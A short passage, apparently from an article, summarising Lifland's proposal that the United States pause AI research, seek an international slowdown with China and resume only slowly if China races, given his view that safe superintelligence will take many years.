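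The second answer is a treaty. Lifland would have the United States pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it was serious, and then try hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If China seemed determined to race regardless, American companies would resume as slowly as they could without losing. He thinks making superintelligence safe will take many years, much longer than the American lead. By his reasoning, a ban in one country could allow time for negotiations but could not prevent superintelligence from being built.
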